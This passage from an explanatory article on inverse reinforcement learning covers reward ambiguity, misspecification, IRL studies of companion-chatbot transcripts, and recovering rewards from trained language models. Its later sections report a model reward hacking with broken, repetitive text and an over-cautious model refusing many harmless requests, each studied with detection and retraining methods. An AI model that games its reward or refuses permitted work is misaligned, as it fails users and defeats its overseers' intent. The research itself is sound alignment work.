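The choices that IRL works from, like users' reactions, are indirect evidence of what people want, so a recovered reward can fit every transcript and still be wrong. One cause is *reward ambiguity*, where different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. The other is *misspecification*, where the model is built on wrong assumptions about how a speaker's goals lead to behaviour. Collecting more transcripts of the same kind fixes neither problem.

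### Two helpers with the same transcripts

The helper from the worked example asks 80% of the time when the problem is unclear and advises 90% of the time when it is clear. A reward for advice that fits produces these percentages, but so does a second reward:

| | Values fitting advice | Values asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about an unclear problem | 0 | ln 3.6 (1.28) |
| Advise on an unclear problem | 0 | 0 |
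| Advise on a clear problem | ln 3.6 (1.28) | 0 |
| Ask a needless question | ln 0.1 (−2.30) | ln 0.1 (−2.30) |

The first helper asks questions to give good advice, while the second likes asking about problems and gets nothing from giving advice, whether good or bad.

Both rewards come from the rearranged noisy-rationality formula, which without discounting is

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

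The transcripts provide π, but V is unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that for every possible V, exactly one reward fits π, if the discount factor is below one and the speaker takes every action at least occasionally. The same is true in the example, which has no discounting, because every conversation ends and V is 0 after the end.

The values found earlier, V(unclear) = ln 5 and V(clear) = ln 4, give back the first reward. For the second, V(unclear) stays the same and V(clear) falls to −ln 0.9, or about 0.11:

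asking about an unclear problem: ln 0.8 + ln 5 + ln 0.9 = ln 3.6

advising on a clear problem: ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 − 0 = 0

A needless question leaves the problem clear, so V cancels and the reward is ln 0.1 in both cases. The transcripts therefore do show how much the helper dislikes needless questions. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, n states with k actions each have nk rewards in total, but behaviour fixes only n(k − 1) of them. Here there are four rewards and two observed percentages, which leaves two unknowns.

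The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, the technique that El Asri and colleagues used to reward progress. It gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

r′ = r + β Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is ln 3.6 when the problem is clear and 0 otherwise. The second helper's reward adds ln 3.6 when the helper asks and subtracts it when the advice comes, so the changes cancel over a complete conversation. A question followed by fitting advice is worth ln 3.6 under both rewards, and blind advice is worth 0.

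Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never changes which policy is best, so designers can use it safely. But this also means IRL can't recover a shaping bonus, because the bonus doesn't affect the behaviour from which IRL infers the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with the starting states and transition probabilities held fixed, the reward is otherwise ambiguous only in situations that never arise in the speaker's conversations, where it could be anything.

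A modeller can always get a single reward function by adding a convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Economists commonly fix the reward of one action at zero in every state. If that action is giving advice, the recovered reward describes the helper who values asking. The convention does not harm predictions of the next ordinary call, but it determines which goal the modeller attributes to the helper.

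### A caller who has to leave

The difference starts to matter when the speaker can't answer questions. Suppose a caller has time to hear one piece of advice but must leave before answering a question. Under the first reward, asking and advising are both worth 0, so the helper asks 50% of the time. Under the second, asking is still worth ln 3.6, so the helper asks 3.6/4.6, or 78%, of the time. A chatbot trained on the second reward would keep questioning people who have no time to reply.

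Such calls would also distinguish the two rewards. If the helper asks in ten of twenty calls, the first reward becomes about 47 times as probable as the second, assuming they were equally probable beforehand. A weaker change would also distinguish them, but it would take more calls. If half of callers hang up when asked about an unclear problem, the first helper asks 67% of the time and the second 79%.

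Changing how conversations start does not help. If callers arrive with a clear problem because they filled in a new form, both helpers advise 90% of the time, as they always have when the problem is clear. If the written account on the form counts as a new kind of state, the old transcripts contain no evidence about its reward.

Each test also rules out only some rivals. A third helper might enjoy understanding problems and so value the caller's answer instead of the question. This helper has no reason to question the caller who is running for a train, so it behaves just like the first. Telling the two apart would require callers who explain their problem and then leave before hearing any advice.

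### Bad goals or bad planning

In the cases so far, the formula linking reward to behaviour has been correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming such a formula. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's exact policy.

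Even then, the reward could be anything, because for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. An assistant acting on the person's behalf therefore can't rule out serious mistakes. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out useless ones, because some of these are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, in a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. In one useless explanation, the helper wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the helper gets a reward for doing exactly what they do.

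Reversing both the goal and the planning in an explanation also adds hardly any complexity. A helper who wants callers to stay confused, but plans so perversely that they always end up helping, fits the transcripts as well as one who wants to help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation a sensible person would accept is more complicated than the useless ones, but this part is a conjecture.

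Transcripts of callers who are running for a train can't distinguish the perverse helper from the ordinary one, because the two act the same in every setting. Nobody believes such a helper exists, but the basis for ruling it out comes from outside the transcripts. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of outside belief a *normative assumption*, and suggest that people agree about each other's motives because they share many of these assumptions. The problem is harder in less extreme cases. A friend who offers solutions as soon as someone starts crying may want the crying to stop, or may want to comfort them and be bad at it.

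### How wrong can the formula be?

IRL algorithms assume a planner, usually a noisily rational one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in that assumption are tolerable given unlimited data. They show that an algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no such errors.

The version of noisy rationality in Bayesian IRL, which scores each action by its value if the speaker acts optimally afterwards, tolerates much more error. The inferred reward has the correct best policies if and only if the speaker takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the reward also has to rank every other policy correctly, the modeller can be wrong only about the amount of noise. Maximum causal entropy also allows for a wrong noise level, and its overall robustness is between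 that of the other two.

Habit and social obligation can easily break the condition, because they can lead speakers to usually say something they don't much value. For example, the helper's employer might require a question in 60% of unclear cases. If the helper asks in 80% of unclear cases overall, they must be asking in half of the remaining cases, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Those free choices show no preference for asking over blind advice. If the rewards in the unclear state are zero, as in the first solution, the reward for fitting advice is ln 0.9, or about −0.1, instead of 1.28.

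These tolerances also require the correct discount factor and transition probabilities, which in a conversation are mostly the other person's responses. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that nobody can guarantee this. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. If any reward is possible, then:

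- with a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, however small, no algorithm based on the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 (unless actions have no effect on what happens next)
- the same is true of transition probabilities that are wrong by any amount
- for noisily rational models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy rules out any guarantee below 1

These results concern worst cases, which are rather special. A helper who asks 51% of the time and one who asks 49% may have opposite preferences, and the distance doesn't depend on how weak those preferences are, so confusing the two can count as the largest possible error. For the discount factor, the worst cases are rewards in which large amounts nearly cancel. If a question has a reward of 100 and the advice after it has a reward of −100, a modeller who uses a β of 0.99 instead of 1 gets a total of 1 instead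 of 0. That error is most of the reward for fitting advice in the example.

In the example, where only two rewards are free to vary, small modelling errors have little effect. If 5% of callers hang up when asked about an unclear problem and the modeller overlooks this, the inferred value of fitting advice is 1.28 instead of 1.35. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. It is therefore worth improving the model of how people talk, even though it will never be exact.

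### What the transcript leaves out

In an essay in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe more everyday ways the model can be wrong. An observer can misjudge what a person could do, what they knew or what they were working towards.

If a helper never offers refunds, IRL may infer that they dislike giving refunds, when in fact they aren't allowed to. IRL may also infer the wrong preference if it misjudges what someone knows. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Likewise, a colleague who hasn't heard that a man's father died may ask how his father is, and will seem cruel to an observer who assumes the colleague knew.

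A transcript also omits earlier conversations. Of the 20 conversations in 100 where the helper seems to give blind advice, perhaps ten are with repeat callers whose problem the helper already knows. Correcting for this raises the inferred value of advice that fits from 1.28 to about 2.0. Losing tone of voice has a similar effect, because "fine, go on" is assigned to the same state whether the caller was eager or furious.

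Hidden motives cause a more persistent error. The economists' version of noisy rationality allows for reasons the observer can't see, but it assumes these reasons vary independently from one turn to the next. A helper whose bonus depends on selling a warranty has the same hidden reason on every turn. An observer who doesn't know about the bonus may conclude that the helper thinks warranties are good for callers.

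Long-term plans are hard to infer because most data consists of short extracts from many people's lives. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A slightly flawed model of the real goal might do worse, so choosing the model with the best predictions can mean choosing the wrong goal. Similarly, a salesperson who writes 99 messages about football and then proposes a deal will look like a football fan.

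They also ran a simulation in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days, an IRL model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, that probability jumps back to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributes all her behaviour to noise. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An observer could make the same mistake about someone who puts off an apology through six phone calls to their sister, and conclude that they don't care about apologising.

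Goals can also change during a conversation, but most IRL methods assume a fixed reward. A caller might complain in 90% of their turns in the first half of a call and 10% in the second, once they feel that someone has listened. If the recorded state doesn't distinguish the two halves, the caller seems to complain half the time and have no preference, though they had a strong preference in each half. Adding the caller's current goal to the state would fix this, but the modeller would then have to infer when the goal changed.

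### Two people adapting to each other

All of these difficulties can arise with a single speaker, but a second speaker adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose two colleagues can each either talk openly or make small talk. Openness is worth 2 to each if both are open, and 0 to someone who is open alone. Small talk is always worth 1 to the person making it. Each colleague therefore does best by matching what they expect the other to do. Both being open and both making small talk are *equilibria*, meaning that neither person would gain by changing alone.

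If the transcripts show both of them being open, a different reward fits just as well, in which one of them values openness at 2 whatever the other does. If that person then met a reserved newcomer, they would switch to small talk under the original reward but keep confiding under the other. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this point with the stag hunt, a standard game with the same structure. With one speaker, all the best policies are worth the same, so it matters less which one the speaker follows. Two speakers can settle into equilibria of different value, and the others may no longer be equilibria under a reward inferred from one of them.

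*DIML* (2026), a paper on inferring the rules of a game from how its players behave, notes that Freihaut and Ramponi get more definite answers by adding a bonus for randomness, as maximum causal entropy does. It also cites work by Wu and colleagues that drops the usual assumption that participants know each other's goals. That assumption is especially doubtful in conversation, because people often talk partly to find out what the other person wants.

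Treating one speaker's responses as fixed transition probabilities avoids modeling the conversation as a game, but those probabilities may not hold for a different pair of speakers. Regular callers may answer a helper's questions patiently because that helper's questions have been useful before. A chatbot that uses the helper's reward and transition probabilities may therefore overestimate new callers' patience. The helper may also wrongly believe that callers enjoy a long chat, since people often stay in conversations they want to leave. IRL that uses the callers' true wishes would then incorrectly infer that the helper doesn't care what callers want.

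### Ways to narrow it down

Bayesian IRL represents ambiguity better than a method that picks one reward, but it doesn't separate the two helpers. Their relative probability stays at its prior value however many ordinary calls the algorithm processes. Bayesian IRL also doesn't correct misspecification, and the model that was so confident about Alice was Bayesian.

Observing the same speaker in several settings resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, determines the reward up to a constant. In the helper example, the calls where the caller had to leave are enough to determine V(clear). The only remaining unknown is a constant added to the reward for both actions on the first turn, which the helper earns whichever action they choose.

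Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for "sufficiently different" that a modeller can check from the transition probabilities, although small errors in those probabilities can make the check misleading. They also prove that no number of settings is enough if part of the state, such as the time of day, changes regardless of what anyone does. A helper may love the night shift, but if the hour adds the same amount to the reward of every reply, it never affects which reply they choose. Missing this preference doesn't matter to someone building a chatbot, though it would matter to a manager assigning the helper's shifts.

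*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a researcher who can choose any transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible from a small, logarithmic number of experiments. In dialogue, a researcher could vary these probabilities by having actors play callers who respond in prescribed ways. But the helper has to know how these callers tend to respond, and has to want the same things from them as from real callers. A helper who realises that the caller is an actor may mainly want to look competent.

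Another approach is to use speakers of differing skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible. Each limit rules out the rewards under which that demonstrator would fall further short, and the rewards that remain form the *feasible reward set*. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set and may shrink it. None of the demonstrators has to be good overall, provided that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them over their limit. This could suit a helpline where one person is good at diagnosis and another at calming people down.

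In one test, each demonstrator crossing a grid knew only one of 20 shortcuts. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best route fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.39 to 0.04, but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with a maximum entropy method. In a second test, a small language model learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems, using demonstrations from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The model preferred a correct solution to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while a maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test dialogue, where there is no obvious way to know how far a helper falls short.

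Kim and colleagues' method removes one source of misspecification by not assuming a particular kind of noise, but it leaves much of the ambiguity about the reward. A reward that gives everything the same score always fits the demonstrations, because every policy is optimal under it, so they choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they assume is worse. If all the helpers talk to the same ordinary callers, their conversations also can't distinguish the reward for advice that fits from the reward for asking, whatever the helpers' skill, because every complete conversation has the same total under both.

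The remaining option is to ask the speakers, who can reveal much of what a transcript omits, including company rules, earlier calls and what they thought the other person wanted. They can also say whether they approve of their own behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking in almost any circumstances without valuing it. Someone who snaps at their brother on every call may be in the same position. IRL would infer that this person wants to snap, and would predict their behaviour correctly even if they don't value it.

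But answers are behaviour too, and people choose them partly for how they will sound. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. Specific questions probably work better than general ones. For example, "Would you still ask if the caller had to leave?" could distinguish the two helpers in one turn, if the helper knows the answer and is willing to admit it.

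## What has IRL revealed about deployed chatbots?

Companies know what they rewarded when training their chatbots but seldom publish it, and a chatbot's own account of its reasons may be unreliable. However, researchers can treat the chatbot's replies as choices and infer a reward from its transcripts, as they would for a human speaker.

The result is what Chu and colleagues call the effective reward, not the company's training objective. It reflects everything that shapes what users see, including the language model, the company's written instructions to it and any safety filters. If the company told the chatbot to keep its replies short, the effective reward would change without any retraining. A chatbot may also have picked up habits from human writing that no one rewarded, and these would look like preferences too.

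### Labelling distress and replies

To study how chatbots respond when users are lonely, grieving or otherwise vulnerable, Chu and colleagues used transcripts that Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had collected from AI companion users for *How AI Companionship Develops*. Users chose which of their Character.AI and Replika conversations to donate. Other conversations came from an experiment in which 110 companion users talked once a week for four weeks to a research chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 with minimal instructions and remembered earlier sessions.

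| | Users | Conversations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 110 | 386 | 14,386 |
| Character.AI | 47 | 98 | 6,304 |
| Replika | 45 | 47 | 26,492 |

Half of the Replika conversations have 30 turns or fewer, but a few are so long that the average is 564. More than half of all turns come from 47 conversations.

The user's state is one of five categories:

- distress with an outside cause, such as a bereavement
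- internal distress, such as anxiety with no obvious trigger
- a request for help with a personal problem
- a statement of some significant belief
- none of these, which covers two thirds of users' messages

Each chatbot reply falls into one of seven categories. One is broad and covers setting a boundary, pushing back, and referring the user to outside help. The others are advice, a follow-up question, sympathy for the user's feelings, an expression of care such as "I'm here for you", agreement with a belief, and anything else.

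Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, chose one label for each turn after reading up to four earlier turns. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand as a check. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.70 and 0.59, while their agreement with each other was 0.66. Counting matches with a second-choice label raised these figures to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.81, respectively.

Gemini found about 80% of the replies that the researchers had marked as follow-up questions. But it found only 29% to 34% of those they had put in a single category for boundaries, pushback and referrals, often because it labelled a correction as sympathy. Its rates for this category are therefore too low. It probably missed more pushback than referrals, because its instructions were to use the category whenever a chatbot mentioned a crisis line or a professional.

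Chu and colleagues then fitted maximum causal entropy IRL to each platform. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each user state followed each kind of reply, and used a discount factor of 0.95. The model has a separate reward for each of the 35 combinations of user state and reply, which is enough to reproduce almost any policy. As with the two helpers who had the same transcripts, many sets of rewards would produce the same policy, and a small penalty on large rewards selects one. The main findings are about the policies, which the data determine much better than they determine the rewards.

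### Advice, questions and referrals

GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika all usually gave advice when users asked for help, with no significant differences between them. They differed much more when users were in internal distress and hadn't asked for anything. GPT-4.1's probability of giving advice was then 0.25 higher than Character.AI's and 0.30 higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts mix many characters. It was more likely than GPT-4.1 to offer sympathy or to say something that didn't address the distress.

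These differences may not come from the chatbots alone. People who donate conversations can leave out embarrassing ones, while people in a weekly study know that researchers will read everything. People may also tell a companion they have had for a year things they wouldn't tell a research chatbot. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the results as differences between datasets and settings. Hwang and colleagues found that by the third week, participants' perceptions of the research chatbot were becoming more like their perceptions of their own companions. That makes the experiment more realistic from the user's side, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of chatbot behave alike.

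Only the GPT-4.1 data follow the same users over time. The probability of a follow-up question in response to internal distress fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the last. For distress with an outside cause, it fell by 6.5 points a week. The probability of a boundary, pushback or referral in response to internal distress rose by 3.7 points a week.

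Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement, in which the chatbot increasingly sets limits and refers users to others. Across all the GPT-4.1 conversations, boundary-setting made up 55% of the broad category's increase between the first and last weeks, referrals 37% and pushback 8%. But the first week has only 21 replies in this category, and pushback's share rises to 23% when the earlier weeks are compared with the later ones. The breakdown also leaves out any pushback Gemini missed. The overall rise is better supported, because Claude Opus 4.8 independently relabelled the conversations and also found an increase, from 2.9% to 6.0% of replies, compared with Gemini's 1.0% to 2.5%.

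The decline in questions is better established for distress with an outside cause than for internal distress. When Chu and colleagues analysed the raw counts and allowed for differences between users, only the decline for distress with an outside cause was clear. The slope for internal distress was −0.056, which was not statistically significant.

Changes in users' distress explain little of the decline, because the mix of user states hardly changed from week to week and holding it fixed made almost no difference. The chatbot's memory could explain some of it. If someone described their divorce in the first week, the chatbot has less to ask about in the fourth. The state records only the category of the latest message, so the model can't distinguish a question the chatbot no longer needed to ask from one it should have asked. The helpline's repeat callers caused the same problem. For the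 chatbot, researchers could test this explanation by giving GPT-4.1 the fourth-week messages with and without its memory.

It also isn't clear that fewer questions made the conversations worse. Chu and colleagues cite research linking questions to working through distress instead of dwelling on it, but they did not measure how these users felt afterwards.

Chu and colleagues also compared groups of users. GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask follow-up questions of people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness when they were distressed by something external. Replika was 26 points more likely to ask them questions about internal distress. Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because they tested 518 differences and some groups are very small. Only five differences passed their strictest test, and all five concerned the topic of the conversation rather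 than the kind of user.

### Was IRL necessary?

Chu and colleagues' IRL policy predicted held-out replies about as well overall as smoothed counts, which add a small amount to each reply's count so that no reply has a probability of zero. Each method's score was the average natural log, in nats, of the probability it gave to the chatbot's actual reply. On every platform, the two scores were within about 0.02 nats per turn of each other, so the probabilities typically differed by about 2%.

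This near-tie is unsurprising, because an IRL model with a reward for every combination will reproduce the observed frequencies wherever data are plentiful. IRL has an advantage in rare states. For example, the training data contained only 32 turns in which Character.AI users stated significant beliefs, and IRL gave the actual replies to such turns about three times the probability that smoothed counts did. IRL was also better calibrated on Replika, where its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 22 for counting.

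Including the chatbot's previous reply in the state mattered roughly ten or more times as much as the choice between IRL and counting. A model that included the reply beat all the models that used only the user's current state, including IRL, by 0.20 to 0.50 nats per turn. Its top prediction was correct 5 to 18 percentage points more often.

Chu and colleagues argue for IRL mainly because it gives steadier estimates from small samples, such as those from rare but dangerous situations. With 45 conversations, its margins of error were 16% narrower than those from raw counts. Other statistical methods for small samples might provide the same benefit. They also argue that the usual safety tests, which give a chatbot fixed prompts and score its answers, can't detect a change over weeks of conversation. That is a good reason to study long transcripts, but raw counts would have shown most of the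 same change.

The reward itself would matter more for another use they suggest, simulating what a chatbot would do in new circumstances. In the fitted model, the chatbot chooses each reply partly for the user states it leads to. If users started leaving whenever the chatbot asked a question, the model would predict fewer questions. A language model might not look ahead in this way and might keep asking. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes IRL as a direct way of attributing goals to an agent, but argues that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Anyone with access to the chatbot can also test it in the new circumstances, which is harder with a human helper.

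### Recovering a known reward

Researchers can also train a language model on a reward they have chosen, then check whether IRL recovers it. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) did this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. The reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language. The IRL method looked for a weighted sum of the model's internal features that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original.

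The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. However, an appendix reports that the smaller model's reward identified only half of the toxic test sentences and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. Since half of the test sentences were toxic, these rates imply an accuracy of about 75%, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 84% figure.

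The conditions were also favourable, because Joselowitz and colleagues aimed to learn from what they call perfect demonstrations, with a clean separation between toxic text before training and non-toxic text after it. In another case, where the original training had barely changed the model, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

They also trained the models again, using the recovered rewards. The smaller model initially had a 12.4% probability of producing toxic text. This fell to 6.7% after training on the known reward and to 6.2% after training on the good recovered reward, but rose to 16.5% after training on the poor one. An auditor who doesn't know a chatbot's true reward would need some way to tell whether the recovered one is good or poor.

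Eight recovered rewards were about equally good at classifying sentences, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The model had been trained on a single reward, so this variation shows only how little the examples constrained the recovered reward. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see the variation as a strength, since it might reflect the variety of human preferences. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the range of rewards by giving extra weight to pairs of replies that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

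In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian IRL to measure the remaining uncertainty. They divided the examples into five batches, updated the probabilities of the possible rewards after each one, and then trained a model on the average reward at each stage. With the reward from the first batch, the model avoided toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text that ignored the prompt, a clear case of reward hacking. The rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the known reward did, without this problem.

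Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The recovered reward scored replies from a model trained to be helpful higher than replies from the original model about 73% of the time. Using a model with eight times as many parameters raised this by less than half a percentage point. Helpfulness is the more relevant test for conversation, since a single word can make a sentence toxic but rarely makes it helpful.

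### What training changed

If a chatbot asks many questions, training may have rewarded questions, or the model may have asked them all along. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, separate these possibilities by comparing the chatbot with an earlier version of itself. Rearranging the formula from the example about thumbs-up ratings gives

r(s,a) = c log [π(a|s) / p(a|s)] + a constant for each prompt

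where p is the original model's probability for a reply, π is the trained model's, and a smaller c means harder training.

Suppose a chatbot asked a question in 50% of unclear cases before training and 80% afterwards, and gave advice in the rest. If c is 1, the figures are 0.47 for asking and −0.92 for advising, so training favoured asking by 1.39. Apart from the constant, the discriminator example gives the same figures with these percentages. If the chatbot had already asked 80% of the time before training, both figures would be zero, and its tendency to ask would predate the training. Chu and colleagues' method can't distinguish these two cases because it uses only the finished chatbot.

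For free text, Beigi and colleagues train a separate network to score replies. For each prompt, the network sees one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and has to pick out the trained model's reply. The probability that it picks reply i is

exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

The sum covers only these five replies, which avoids the impossible sum over every reply the model could write.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, after the model was trained with each of five known rewards. The recovered rewards ranked replies much as the known ones did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. New models trained on the recovered rewards were almost as good as the originals, and GPT-4 preferred their replies in 46% to 49% of comparisons. DPO copied the trained model slightly better, but it doesn't produce a separate reward. The main advantage of the recovered reward is that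 researchers can examine its components.

To do so, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down the scoring network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active for any one reply. The reward is then approximately a sum of separate contributions:

r = Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + constant

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is its weight. Beigi and colleagues collect replies known to exploit the reward, for instance by being needlessly long, and compare each feature's average contribution on these replies with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on these replies and contributes more than two standard deviations above its usual amount.

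For a model that had learned to write long replies, this method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o read the passages that activated each feature most and described what they had in common. The descriptions fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too many requests, the method flagged 19 features, which involved stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. Such descriptions are more useful than a single score because a developer may want to remove padding but keep some caveats.

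The flagged features also helped detect other replies that exploited the reward. A randomly chosen exploiting reply scored higher on them than a randomly chosen ordinary reply 86% to 91% of the time. Simple rules did worse, although for the model with long replies, length alone achieved 79%. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. The share of harmless requests that the over-cautious model refused fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it refused slightly more of the harmful ones.

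Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns without anyone specifying them in advance, but it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault. It can therefore explain a known problem and find more cases of it, but the researchers acknowledge that it is less likely to discover a problem nobody has noticed.

An auditor would also need the model from before the training in question, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4.1 or the companion apps. The companies have it, but they can also directly inspect the rewards they used in training. The method may be most useful for open models whose developers publish the versions from before and after training but not the reward. Even then, the method scores one reply at a time, so if training had increased the number of follow-up questions, it could detect the increase but not whether the questions led to better advice or just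 kept the user talking.
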